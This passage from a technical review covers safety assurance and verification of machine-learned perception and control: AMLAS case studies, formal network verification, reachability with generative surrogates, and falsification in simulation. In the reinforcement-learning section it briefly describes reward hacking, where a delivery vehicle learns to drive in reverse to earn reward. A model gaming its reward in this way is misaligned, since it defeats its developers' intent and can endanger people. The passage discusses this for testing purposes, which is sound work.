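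SMIRK's requirements allowed the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The network missed 0.28% overall, but it would have exceeded the limit if tested only on partly hidden pedestrians. Borg and colleagues recorded this weakness in an error log and concluded that the system met its requirements. A separate limit for each condition linked to a hazard would have been safer. For TaxiNet, this could mean applying the bias limit to every short stretch of runway and every type of lighting, and also limiting how long larger errors may last.

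### What the data must be like

Developers define much of a learned component's intended behaviour through its data rather than through a written specification. Under AMLAS, they set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of those data.

Data are relevant if they match the environment and equipment the model will be used with. The example stop-sign detector is for British roads, but the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. Paterson and colleagues argue that the cameras are comparable and that the team can remove signs not used in Britain. This may not be enough, since Germans drive on the right and many of their signs stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones.

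Data are complete when they cover the full range of conditions. The example requires images of every viable combination of weather, light, obscuration and damage, and the team adds synthetic images because it has too few real images of heavy rain. A team can easily cover some conditions thoroughly and overlook others. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 aircraft positions and headings evenly for their TaxiNet experiments, but all the images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. That was suitable for a research study, but an operational system would also need images of intersections and other runways.

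Accuracy requirements cover both measurements and labels. For the stop-sign detector, each box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Labels can be wrong even when experts supply them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model's errors fell by a relative 30% when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Consistent errors are especially troublesome for TaxiNet. If a survey placed the centreline 0.3 metres to one side, the network would learn that bias, and a test using the same survey would not reveal it.

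Balance is about how many examples of each kind a data set contains. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too. A data set can contain equal numbers of healthy and sick patients and still be unbalanced by sex.

In the stop-sign example, balance means an equal number of images of every sign in the Highway Code. To achieve this, the team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus images of speed-limit signs. It isn't obvious that equal numbers make a car safer, and Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data requirements on safety grounds as an open question.

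### Choosing a model and testing it on unseen data

In stage 4, the team trains many candidate models and records why it chose one. The stop-sign team starts from a network already used in an autonomous truck, then picks the candidate that best balances missed signs against false detections. A team risks leaving this choice to a scoring formula without discussing it. Borg and colleagues found that their software's default formula gave 90% of the weight to a score averaged over increasingly strict standards of box overlap. They replaced it with a simpler measure and advised teams to agree on such trade-offs.

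AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. An independent team then tests the chosen model on the verification data, which the developers must not see. If developers try 50 models and keep the one with the best internal score, part of that score is luck, and only fresh data can show how much. The verification data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so they don't need to be balanced.

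Splitting the images at random would put near-duplicates in both the development and verification data. If an aircraft taxied at 5 metres a second and recorded ten images a second, successive TaxiNet images would be only half a metre apart. It would be better to hold back whole runs, days or runways for verification.

SMIRK's developers held back all images of children until verification. The network then detected 93.9% of the children, compared with 97.9% of all pedestrians, and most of the children it missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the required range. This was a useful test on an unfamiliar group, but all three data sets came from the same simulator, in which little varied except the clouds, so the verification data could not show how well the network would perform on real roads.

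Stage 5 can also include mathematical proof, although Paterson and colleagues note that the available techniques do not yet scale to many industrial networks.

### Installing the model

A model that passes verification can still fail on the vehicle. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer stores the network's internal numbers at lower precision, which may make the detector less accurate, so the team has to repeat its verification tests on that computer. The team also records its assumptions, such as the type of camera and the expected conditions, so that monitors can check them in operation.

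Other components can also change the balance of errors. SMIRK's network alone produced false detections at a rate of 0.21% per verification image, above the limit of 0.1%. Adding a second network that rejects unfamiliar images cut the rate to 0.015%, but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The combined system still met the limits for both false detections and missed pedestrians.

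Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. The network worked correctly, but the car had too little room to stop and barely slowed before the collision.

### Components that learn by trial and error

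In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The verification team does not share its plan with the developers.

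Testers also have to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

The method's demonstration uses a simulated vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The learned component controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements are the same as the system's. In 1,000 internal trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time and appeared to meet every requirement. General verification tests gave similar results. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps,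 so the vehicle failed two of its requirements and the developers had to return to stage 3.

The targeted trials were valuable, but the earlier passes were weak evidence. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is too close to 60% to rule out a true rate slightly below it. Imrie and colleagues also compared the 20-step limit with the average mission length, which was 15.5 steps in the general verification tests. Many individual missions could still have taken well over 20 steps.

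### Who has used AMLAS

SMIRK is the most detailed independent test of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues, from Swedish research institutes and companies, describe it as the first complete application of the method without its inventors, although York gave the team a workshop. They found that AMLAS worked well alongside ISO 21448, an automotive safety standard, and they produced all 34 of the documents and other artefacts that AMLAS then prescribed. The safety case was large even though the system only had to work in clear daylight, on rural roads, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The project shows that outsiders can follow AMLAS, but SMIRK ran only in simulation, so there is no evidence of how safe it would be on a road.

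Other evidence comes from York or projects it supported. Paterson and colleagues report that a team applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, the experimental sepsis system, and found the first two stages hardest. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. York researchers also produced a full safety argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires. According to Paterson and colleagues, AMLAS has supported guidance from Britain's defence research laboratory and the English health service, as well as an international standard for AI in road vehicles. This shows that the method is influential but does not establish that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues claim only some evidence that it is applicable, and are running further case studies.

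Some of the criticism comes from York too, including from Habli, one of AMLAS's developers. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 of the York programme's demonstrator projects. They argue that safety assurance often concentrates on technical measures and neglects the people and organisations around the technology. Only one project, on AI for ambulance calls, had used a method for analysing the wider work system. The criticism applies to the projects in general, but AMLAS covers only the learned component and could easily encourage the same narrow focus if a team used it alone.

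*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing safety cases for self-driving cars do not cover the hazards created when cars take instructions in ordinary language, such as "reverse". It proposes separate arguments that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. A team using AMLAS could include both as requirements in stage 1, provided that someone had already identified the hazard. Setting measurable limits would be harder, because an instruction to reverse may be safe in an empty car park but fatal if a pedestrian is behind the car.

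## Proving properties of the network and the closed loop

When an independent team tests a network on held-back images, as AMLAS requires, the results cover only those images. Formal verification can cover every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Katz and colleagues state the basic question in a form that suits any network. If the network computes a function $f$, $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ is a set of outputs to avoid, is it true that

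$$x \in X \implies f(x) \notin Y\,?$$

For a network that turns an aircraft's position into a steering command, $X$ could contain every position from 2 to 3 metres right of the centreline, and $Y$ every command that steers farther right. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether any input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$. It can finish with a proof that none does, an input that does (a counterexample), or no answer.

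### Bounding a network's output

Most verifiers calculate limits on what the network can output. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

and suppose that $y$ must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper limit for the result of each operation in turn. Since $x$ lies between -1 and 1, so does $-x$, and each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1. Adding the limits gives $[0, 2]$, which is too loose to prove the requirement. The true range is $[0, 1]$, because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$. The upper limit is too high because interval arithmetic adds the two maxima, although the first ReLU reaches 1 only when $x = 1$ and the second only when $x = -1$.

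The verifier can remove this error by splitting the inputs at zero. For $x$ between -1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum lies in $[0, 1]$. The other half gives the same range, with the roles of the two ReLUs reversed. Together the halves cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

A verifier can get the same result without a split by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. Between -1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels the $x$ terms and gives $y \le 1$. This works better than plain intervals because the bounds include how each ReLU depends on $x$. The strongest current verifiers pass linear bounds through the network, split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat.

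Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the 32 ReLUs in the small TaxiNet have up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Good bounds avoid most of this work by showing that many ReLUs cannot switch within the set of inputs.

A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, which is why it failed to prove a true statement about $y$. Splitting can make a verifier for ReLU networks complete, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that software can analyse exactly.

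Soundness matters more for a safety case, because a false proof can lead to deaths while a missing answer causes delay. Verification tools can easily be unsound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that one entrant, SobolBox, searched for the extremes of a network's output by sampling and declared a property proved if the extremes it found were acceptable. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The judges penalised two of its answers on a benchmark of 21 questions about generated images of a car ahead.

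### How large a network verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions and 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It answered 3,108 questions without a penalty.

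Sixty of the questions concerned the small TaxiNet joined to a network that generates its images. Nine tools answered all 60, so questions about a single pass through this system are now routine. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was more than 600 times the size of that combined network, and the winner answered all 18 questions about it. However, each of those 18 covered only whether limited changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph could alter the label.

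A network's architecture can affect how hard it is to verify more than its size does. The competition included two vision transformers, which belong to the same family as the networks behind modern chatbots. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks sorted only about 60% of photographs correctly into ten categories. The verification questions allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range, but the winning tool still produced proofs for only 123 of the 200 questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is hard to trust because the designers had removed most questions with a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The judges also penalised ACT on ten questions elsewhere in the competition.

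Even NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network.

### Following the loop over many steps

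Engineers use reachability analysis to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, because proving that no single output of the network steers the wrong way does not establish this. They start with a set of possible states, calculate every state the system could be in one step later, and repeat. If the set never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers. If the set stops changing, the result also holds for all later times.

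Exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. If the enclosure stays clear of the runway's edge, the true set must too, but if it touches the edge, the check is inconclusive because the true set may still be clear.

The trouble is that each step starts from the previous enclosure, errors included. TaxiNet's steering law shows how fast these errors can grow. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error $\theta$ between 0 and 1 degree, the network's estimates are perfect, and the sideways drift is small enough to ignore. The steering command is $-0.44\,\theta$, and after one second the new heading error is

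$$\theta - 0.44\,\theta = 0.56\,\theta.$$

The range of the heading error has shrunk from 1 degree to 0.56. But a verifier that bounds the steering first gets a steering range of -0.44 to 0. Adding this to the heading error's original range of 0 to 1 gives -0.44 to 1, which is 1.44 degrees wide. This pairs the smallest heading error with the steering command for the largest, the same mistake as in the interval arithmetic for the two ReLUs. After five steps, the calculated range is about 6.2 degrees wide, while the true range is less than 0.06 degrees wide.

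Dividing the range into ten cells of 0.1 degrees and applying the same method to each gives a combined range of about 0.65 degrees after one step, much closer to 0.56. But each extra variable multiplies the number of cells, so this works only for systems with few variables.

### A generative network in place of the camera

An image has too many variables to divide in this way. Dividing an aircraft's crosstrack and heading errors into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 cells. Splitting each of the small TaxiNet's 128 pixels into just "light" and "dark" would give $2^{128}$ cells, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

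The lack of a specification is a more basic obstacle, since nobody can write down the set $X$ of possible runway images. Engineers can try to prove properties for small pixel changes to a known image, but that covers only noise, not skid marks or changes in the light.

In 2021, Katz and colleagues avoided both problems by using a perception surrogate, a generative model that replaces the camera and the scene. Their method has five steps.

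1. They trained a generator to draw an 8-by-16 runway image for any given crosstrack and heading error. A second network tried to tell the generator's images from the training images, and each network improved by competing with the other. Two extra inputs, known as latent variables, represent whatever differs between images taken from the same position, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
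2. They trained a simpler network to imitate this generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original's structure. The simpler one has four layers of 256 ReLUs.
3. They connected the generator's output to the input of TaxiNet. The combined network takes four numbers (the two errors and the two latent variables) and produces the estimates that determine the steering, so the image is now an internal detail.
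4. They cut the range of positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering commands possible for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
5. They used the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next from each cell.

The result is a map of 16,384 cells with arrows between them, which ordinary algorithms can search. The first property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. The algorithm marks every cell beyond the edge, then every cell with an arrow to a marked cell, and continues until nothing changes. The unmarked cells are proved safe, and they include every position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. In some of them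 the aircraft probably has no time to turn, but others may be marked only because the bounds are loose, and the method does not show which.

The second property was that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre of the runway. For all starting positions on the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and then stopped changing.

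Cai and colleagues later tightened this second result. They tracked how the steering depends on the aircraft's state, and they joined two passes round the loop into one larger network so that the verifier rounded its results to whole cells less often. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240. The aircraft could therefore never have reached nearly two-thirds of the original region, which had been included only because of the method's approximations.

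### How well the generator covers the camera's images

These proofs hold for every image the generator can draw, so their value depends on what it can draw. Katz and colleagues measured this by taking each training image $o_i$, with its known state $s_i$, and finding the closest image that the generator $G$ could produce for that state:

$$d_i = \min_{z}\ \lVert G(z, s_i) - o_i \rVert,$$

where $z$ stands for the latent variables. The recall at a distance $r$ is the share of training images for which $d_i \le r$. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. If the difference were spread evenly over all 128 pixels, the same distance would mean a change of about 9% of the full brightness range in each.

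Recall is good for comparing generators. One candidate generated the runway only as it appears between two dashes, a common fault known as mode collapse, and it scored clearly worse. Recall is weaker as evidence for safety because it compares the generator with its training images, which all came from a flight simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway. Also, no distance between generated and training images is known to be small enough, because a slight difference in an image can sometimes change a network's output greatly.

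The team also had to decide which generated images to count. In its first results, extreme latent values often produced images with odd artefacts, so it narrowed the range of both variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. Recall barely fell, and excluding images that no camera would take is reasonable. But the team chose the new range after seeing the verification results, so a reviewer of the safety case should ask how the choice was justified.

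### Leaving the network out of the proof

The limit on TaxiNet's biases in the previous section came from the steering law alone, so it is a requirement on the network and does not describe how the network actually behaves. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of reasoning and applied it to an aircraft that uses Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet.

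Researchers in one study split the system into two parts: the controller and the aircraft's motion, which conventional tools can analyse, and the camera and the network. They first checked that the aircraft is safe if all the network's estimates are correct, which exposes any fault in the controller. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates could lead there. Ruling out those sequences gives the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the modelled aircraft safe, so any network that violates it can let the aircraft fail.

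In their simplest model, the aircraft's position falls into one of three bands (left, middle or right), and so does its heading. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band, between 2.7 and 8 metres from the centreline, and points to the right by more than about 12 degrees. Only a left turn keeps it safe. Of the nine possible estimates, three make the controller turn left:

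- the correct estimate;
- the middle band, pointing right;
- the right-hand band, pointing straight ahead.

The network may therefore misjudge either the position or the heading by one band, but not both. This requirement allows harmless mistakes but not dangerous ones, and testers can use it to pass or fail the network's output on each image.

The method works with finer divisions. With 101 position bands and three headings, the network has 303 possible outputs, and a laptop derived the assumption in 82 seconds. But the model of the aircraft is still crude. In the three-band version, an aircraft pointing to one side moves a whole band sideways in a single step.

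It is harder to show that the real network satisfies the assumption when it processes images from a real camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the assumption as a requirement for training and testing, and as the basis of a runtime monitor.

A related technique uses measured error rates instead of the worst case. For each true state, engineers record how often the network gives each estimate, and a model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft goes too far off the centreline. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Error rates measured on bright images would therefore give the wrong probability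 at dusk, so engineers need separate error rates for different lighting conditions and a way to tell which apply.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues study a harder problem than taxiing at 5 metres per second with a 128-pixel camera, in which a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A generator produces 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images from the distance to the obstacle, a network estimates the distance from each image, and a learned controller chooses the braking force 20 times a second. The researchers divide distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into a grid of 100 by 100 cells.

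The basic method, which analysed one step at a time, could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that was 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. In one step, a twentieth of a second, such a car moves less than 2 centimetres, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. Some of the car's possible positions cross into the next cell, so the method counts that whole cell as reachable. This repeats at each step until the calculated set reaches the obstacle, although the real car would have stopped long before.

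Joining two steps into one network made it possible to prove 384 cells safe, and joining three raised that to 2,669. Simulations found a collision in 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868 undecided. A slower controller, which issued 10 commands a second, was easier to verify and left only 7.4% of cells undecided, even though the car performed slightly worse. The car moved farther between steps, so rounding mattered less. An engineer who chose a design by the number of cells proved safe could therefore choose the one that brakes less well.

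Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all the remaining cells. Their procedure starts with methods that need little computation. It simulates thousands of random starts in each cell and marks the cell as falsified if any of them ends in a collision. For the other cells it calculates reachable sets forwards, splits the cells that remain undecided, and tries joining several steps together. Finally, it works backwards from the collision to calculate which states could still lead to one, and checks that the forward set at some intermediate moment contains none of them. This last method produced 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs. Joining several steps together, which had been the key to the earlier results, produced only three, and the team does not yet know why.

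| System and method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, 2024 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The first team did not specify its hardware, so the amounts of computation are not strictly comparable. Cells that the earlier method had left undecided took about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours.

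### How many of the failures are the controller's fault

A system that fails in 34.64% of cells sounds dreadful, but many of those cells describe a car that is already too close and too fast. The appendix to the paper gives the figures needed to count them. The car slows by 2.53 m/s² with no braking command, and full braking adds 5.40, for a maximum of 7.93 m/s². The unsafe set contains every state with a distance of zero or less, so the car may stop a hair's breadth from the obstacle and still pass. From speed $v$, the shortest possible stopping distance is $v^2/(2 \times 7.93)$. Any state with less distance than this ends in a collision whatever the controller does. The share of the grid that these states occupy is

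$$\frac{1}{60 \times 30}\int_0^{30} \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7.93}\,dv = \frac{567.5}{1800} \approx 31.5\%.$$

The formula is valid across the whole grid, because even at 30 metres per second the car can stop in about 57 metres.

The comparison with 34.64% needs two small corrections. One failing state falsifies a whole cell, and the simulated car travels slightly farther than the formula predicts because its speed changes only 20 times a second. With both corrections, about 3,310 cells contain a state from which no controller could prevent failure. Better perception or control might have prevented the failures in only around 150 of the 3,464 falsified cells, which is also why the falsified count hardly changes between the grey and colour systems. The percentages are shares of grid cells and do not measure risk on a road, because the grid includes states that rarely occur there, such as driving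 at 108 km/h 5 metres behind a parked car.

### Colour images and attention

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator as well as the procedure. The earlier colour generator was so large that the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100 processor. Their replacement has about 29,000 parameters, less than a hundredth as many, and trains in half a minute. It also reproduces unseen simulator images more closely, with a structural similarity score of 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the earlier generator, where 1 is a perfect match.

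The newer generator has one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. This is an improvement for a safety case because a proof for every height of the sun can be compared directly with the operating context. The proof is stricter than necessary, since the verifier allows the sun to jump from the horizon to overhead between consecutive images. The latent variables in the older generators have no physical meaning, and the grey braking system allows each of its four to vary only between -0.01 and 0.01, so nobody can say what weather or lighting the 6,536 proofs cover.

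*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) goes further and removes the latent variables. It argues that they exist to make generated images diverse, while verification requires a tight set of physically plausible images. Without them, the surrogate generates one image per state, which is easier to verify. But a proof about one image per state doesn't cover changes in lighting and weather, which cause many of the failures engineers worry about.

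The colour result covers 82% of the grid so far. Of the undecided cells, the team has analysed only three. The team estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The result also depends on using a convolutional network to estimate distance in place of the original benchmark's attention network, which weighs different parts of the image against each other.

In a smaller experiment, networks that used attention were harder to verify. With about ten GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells for the convolutional network, 55 for an attention network of similar size, and 10 for the full-sized attention network. The full-sized network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the other two. A developer who insists on a proof may therefore have to accept more than twice the distance error, and it isn't obvious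 that the car would be safer.

### What the proof covers

A proof of this kind covers a surrogate camera and a set of equations, and either can be wrong. The braking equations fix the maximum deceleration at 7.93 m/s², which stops a car travelling at 20 m/s in about 25 metres. If a wet road reduced the maximum to 5 m/s², the car would need 40 metres, and it would collide from some starting points in verified cells. The taxiing equations use a constant speed and leave out wind.

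The surrogate is the more troubling of the two because engineers have long experience measuring brakes but very little measuring how completely a generator covers real-world conditions. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their surrogate matches the camera it replaces, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated images. They also do not claim that their bounds remain sound under rounding errors. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, so their proof does not cover the morning light and shadows that Fremont and colleagues found caused problems for Boeing's version of TaxiNet.

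Defenders of the approach accept most of this. Cai and colleagues state that safety with a generated camera does not guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that the method still offers analysis that simulations and tests cannot. Five thousand simulated starts in a cell can all end safely while another start in the same cell ends in a collision, and only a proof can rule that out. In the braking results for the grey system, the 2024 simulations found 3,463 unsafe cells, and the complete analysis two years later found one more. Dense simulation had therefore already found almost every failure in this system, but nobody could have known that before the proofs were finished.

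Akinwande and colleagues add that failures found in generative models of this type have carried over to real machines. This is good evidence for using surrogates to find faults, but weaker evidence for using them to rule faults out. Engineers can recreate a predicted collision on a test track to see whether it happens, but when a surrogate predicts no collisions in 6,536 cells, they can check only a sample of those cells.

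## Searching for failures in simulation and repairing them

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still search for conditions in which it fails. An automated search of this kind, called falsification, needs only a specification and a simulator that can run the system, so it works on networks far too large to verify.

### How the search works

Falsification starts by describing the environment with meaningful parameters, such as the time of day. A search over the pixels of Boeing's TaxiNet images would have to vary 216,000 numbers and might return a pattern of noise that no camera would record. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) explain in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that meaningful parameters make the search space much smaller and ensure that engineers can interpret any failure.

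The TaxiNet study used VerifAI, Berkeley's toolkit, together with Scenic, a programming language that describes an environment as a set of probability distributions. The Scenic program for the runway is 16 lines long and sets six parameters:

- the aircraft's starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side;
- its distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres;
- its heading, up to 30 degrees to either side;
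- the time, from 6 am to 6 pm;
- the type of cloud, from six options;
- the rain, which is absent in two-thirds of runs.

The requirement also has to be in a form that software can check. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. In this notation, Boeing's 1.5-metre rule is

$$\Box\,(|p| \le 1.5),$$

where the square means "at every moment". The relaxed rule, for runs that start farther from the centreline, is

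$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(|p| \le 1.5).$$

The diamond means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds", and each run lasts 30 seconds.

VerifAI gives each run a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For the relaxed rule, the score works out as

$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_{10 \le t \le 30} |p(t)|.$$

An aircraft that strays at most 0.2 metres after the first 10 seconds scores 1.3, and one that strays 1.4 metres scores 0.1. Both pass, but the scores, unlike a plain pass or fail, show that the second came much closer to failing, so the search can try similar conditions next.

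### Choosing the next test

Random sampling picks conditions according to their probability in the Scenic program, so the share of failures estimates how often the system would fail in those conditions. Random samples can leave gaps by chance, while Halton sampling uses a fixed sequence of numbers that covers the space more evenly.

Other methods use the results of earlier runs to choose new tests. Cross-entropy sampling divides each parameter's range into intervals and tests more often in those that have produced failures. Bayesian optimisation, which *D4+* (2025) uses with VerifAI to find dangerous driving manoeuvres, builds a statistical model of the score and updates it after each simulation. Both methods are designed to favour conditions in which the system is likely to fail, so the share of failures they find is a poor guide to how often it would fail in use.

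Cross-entropy sampling can also keep finding the same kind of failure. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, reduce this problem by choosing the interval $j$ with the highest value of

$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of runs in that interval that failed, $T_j$ is the number of runs there, and $t$ is the total number of runs. Suppose that after 100 runs, one interval has had 40 runs with a 20% failure rate, and another has had five runs with no failures. Their values are 0.68 and 1.36, so the next test goes to the second interval, which the search has barely explored. In seven simulated driving scenarios, this method found only slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy sampling, and the failures were more varied.

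### Looking for the most likely failure

A search for the worst violation can return events that no system could survive. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into an autonomous car's lane at the last moment. Their method instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the environment while the system under test stays fixed. At each step it chooses a disturbance $a_i$, such as a gust of wind, whose probability the engineers have modelled. The aim is to maximise

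$$\prod_i p(a_i) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure.}$$

The algorithm receives $\log p(a_i)$ as its reward at each step, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the run ends safely, the algorithm receives a large penalty, which is reduced if the system came close to failing.

Julian and colleagues tried this on the small TaxiNet. In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the network had never left the aircraft much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The team then let the algorithm alter the brightness of the pixels once a second. A verifier calculated which alteration of a given size would change the steering most, so the algorithm had to choose only a size and a direction instead of 128 pixel values.

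When each pixel could change by at most 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found changes that took the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline in 26 steps. Random changes of up to 3.5% never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline. The team also replayed one failure from different starting points and found that the aircraft reached the taxiway's edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes.

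It is less clear that these failures are likely. The team based each alteration's probability only on its size, so a carefully chosen pattern counted as being as likely as random noise of the same size. Dirt or glare would rarely produce the most harmful pattern 26 times in a row.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of possible collisions. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first warning. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the algorithm then chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

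### Finding the causes of TaxiNet's failures

Fremont and colleagues ran the full-sized TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. After its first tests, the Berkeley team trained a copy of the network, once Boeing had disclosed how it trained the original. In over 4,000 random runs, the copy met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2%, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. The original gave qualitatively the same results.

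Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them, but explaining them was harder. The team plotted the score against each parameter. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also failed between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where scores fell to about -30, meaning the aircraft strayed more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the intersection obscured both the centreline and the edge markings.

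The effect of clouds was more puzzling. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under a clear sky. Bright light could not be the problem, because the system did very well at noon. When the team compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

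To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon when shadows were on, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is better evidence than the plots, which showed only that failures were common on clear afternoons.

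### Retraining the network

The failures all came from the network's estimates, so the team retrained the network. They generated new images from the Scenic program and kept the total number of training images the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the relaxed rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spaced (Halton) samples | 83% | 0.6% |
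| Extra samples from the weak stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

General retraining, with random or evenly spaced samples, made performance consistent across the day and for every type of cloud. But the intersection remained a problem, so the team tried targeted retraining. They took half of the training images from between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth, and increased the share from the first 400 metres, where performance was also weak.

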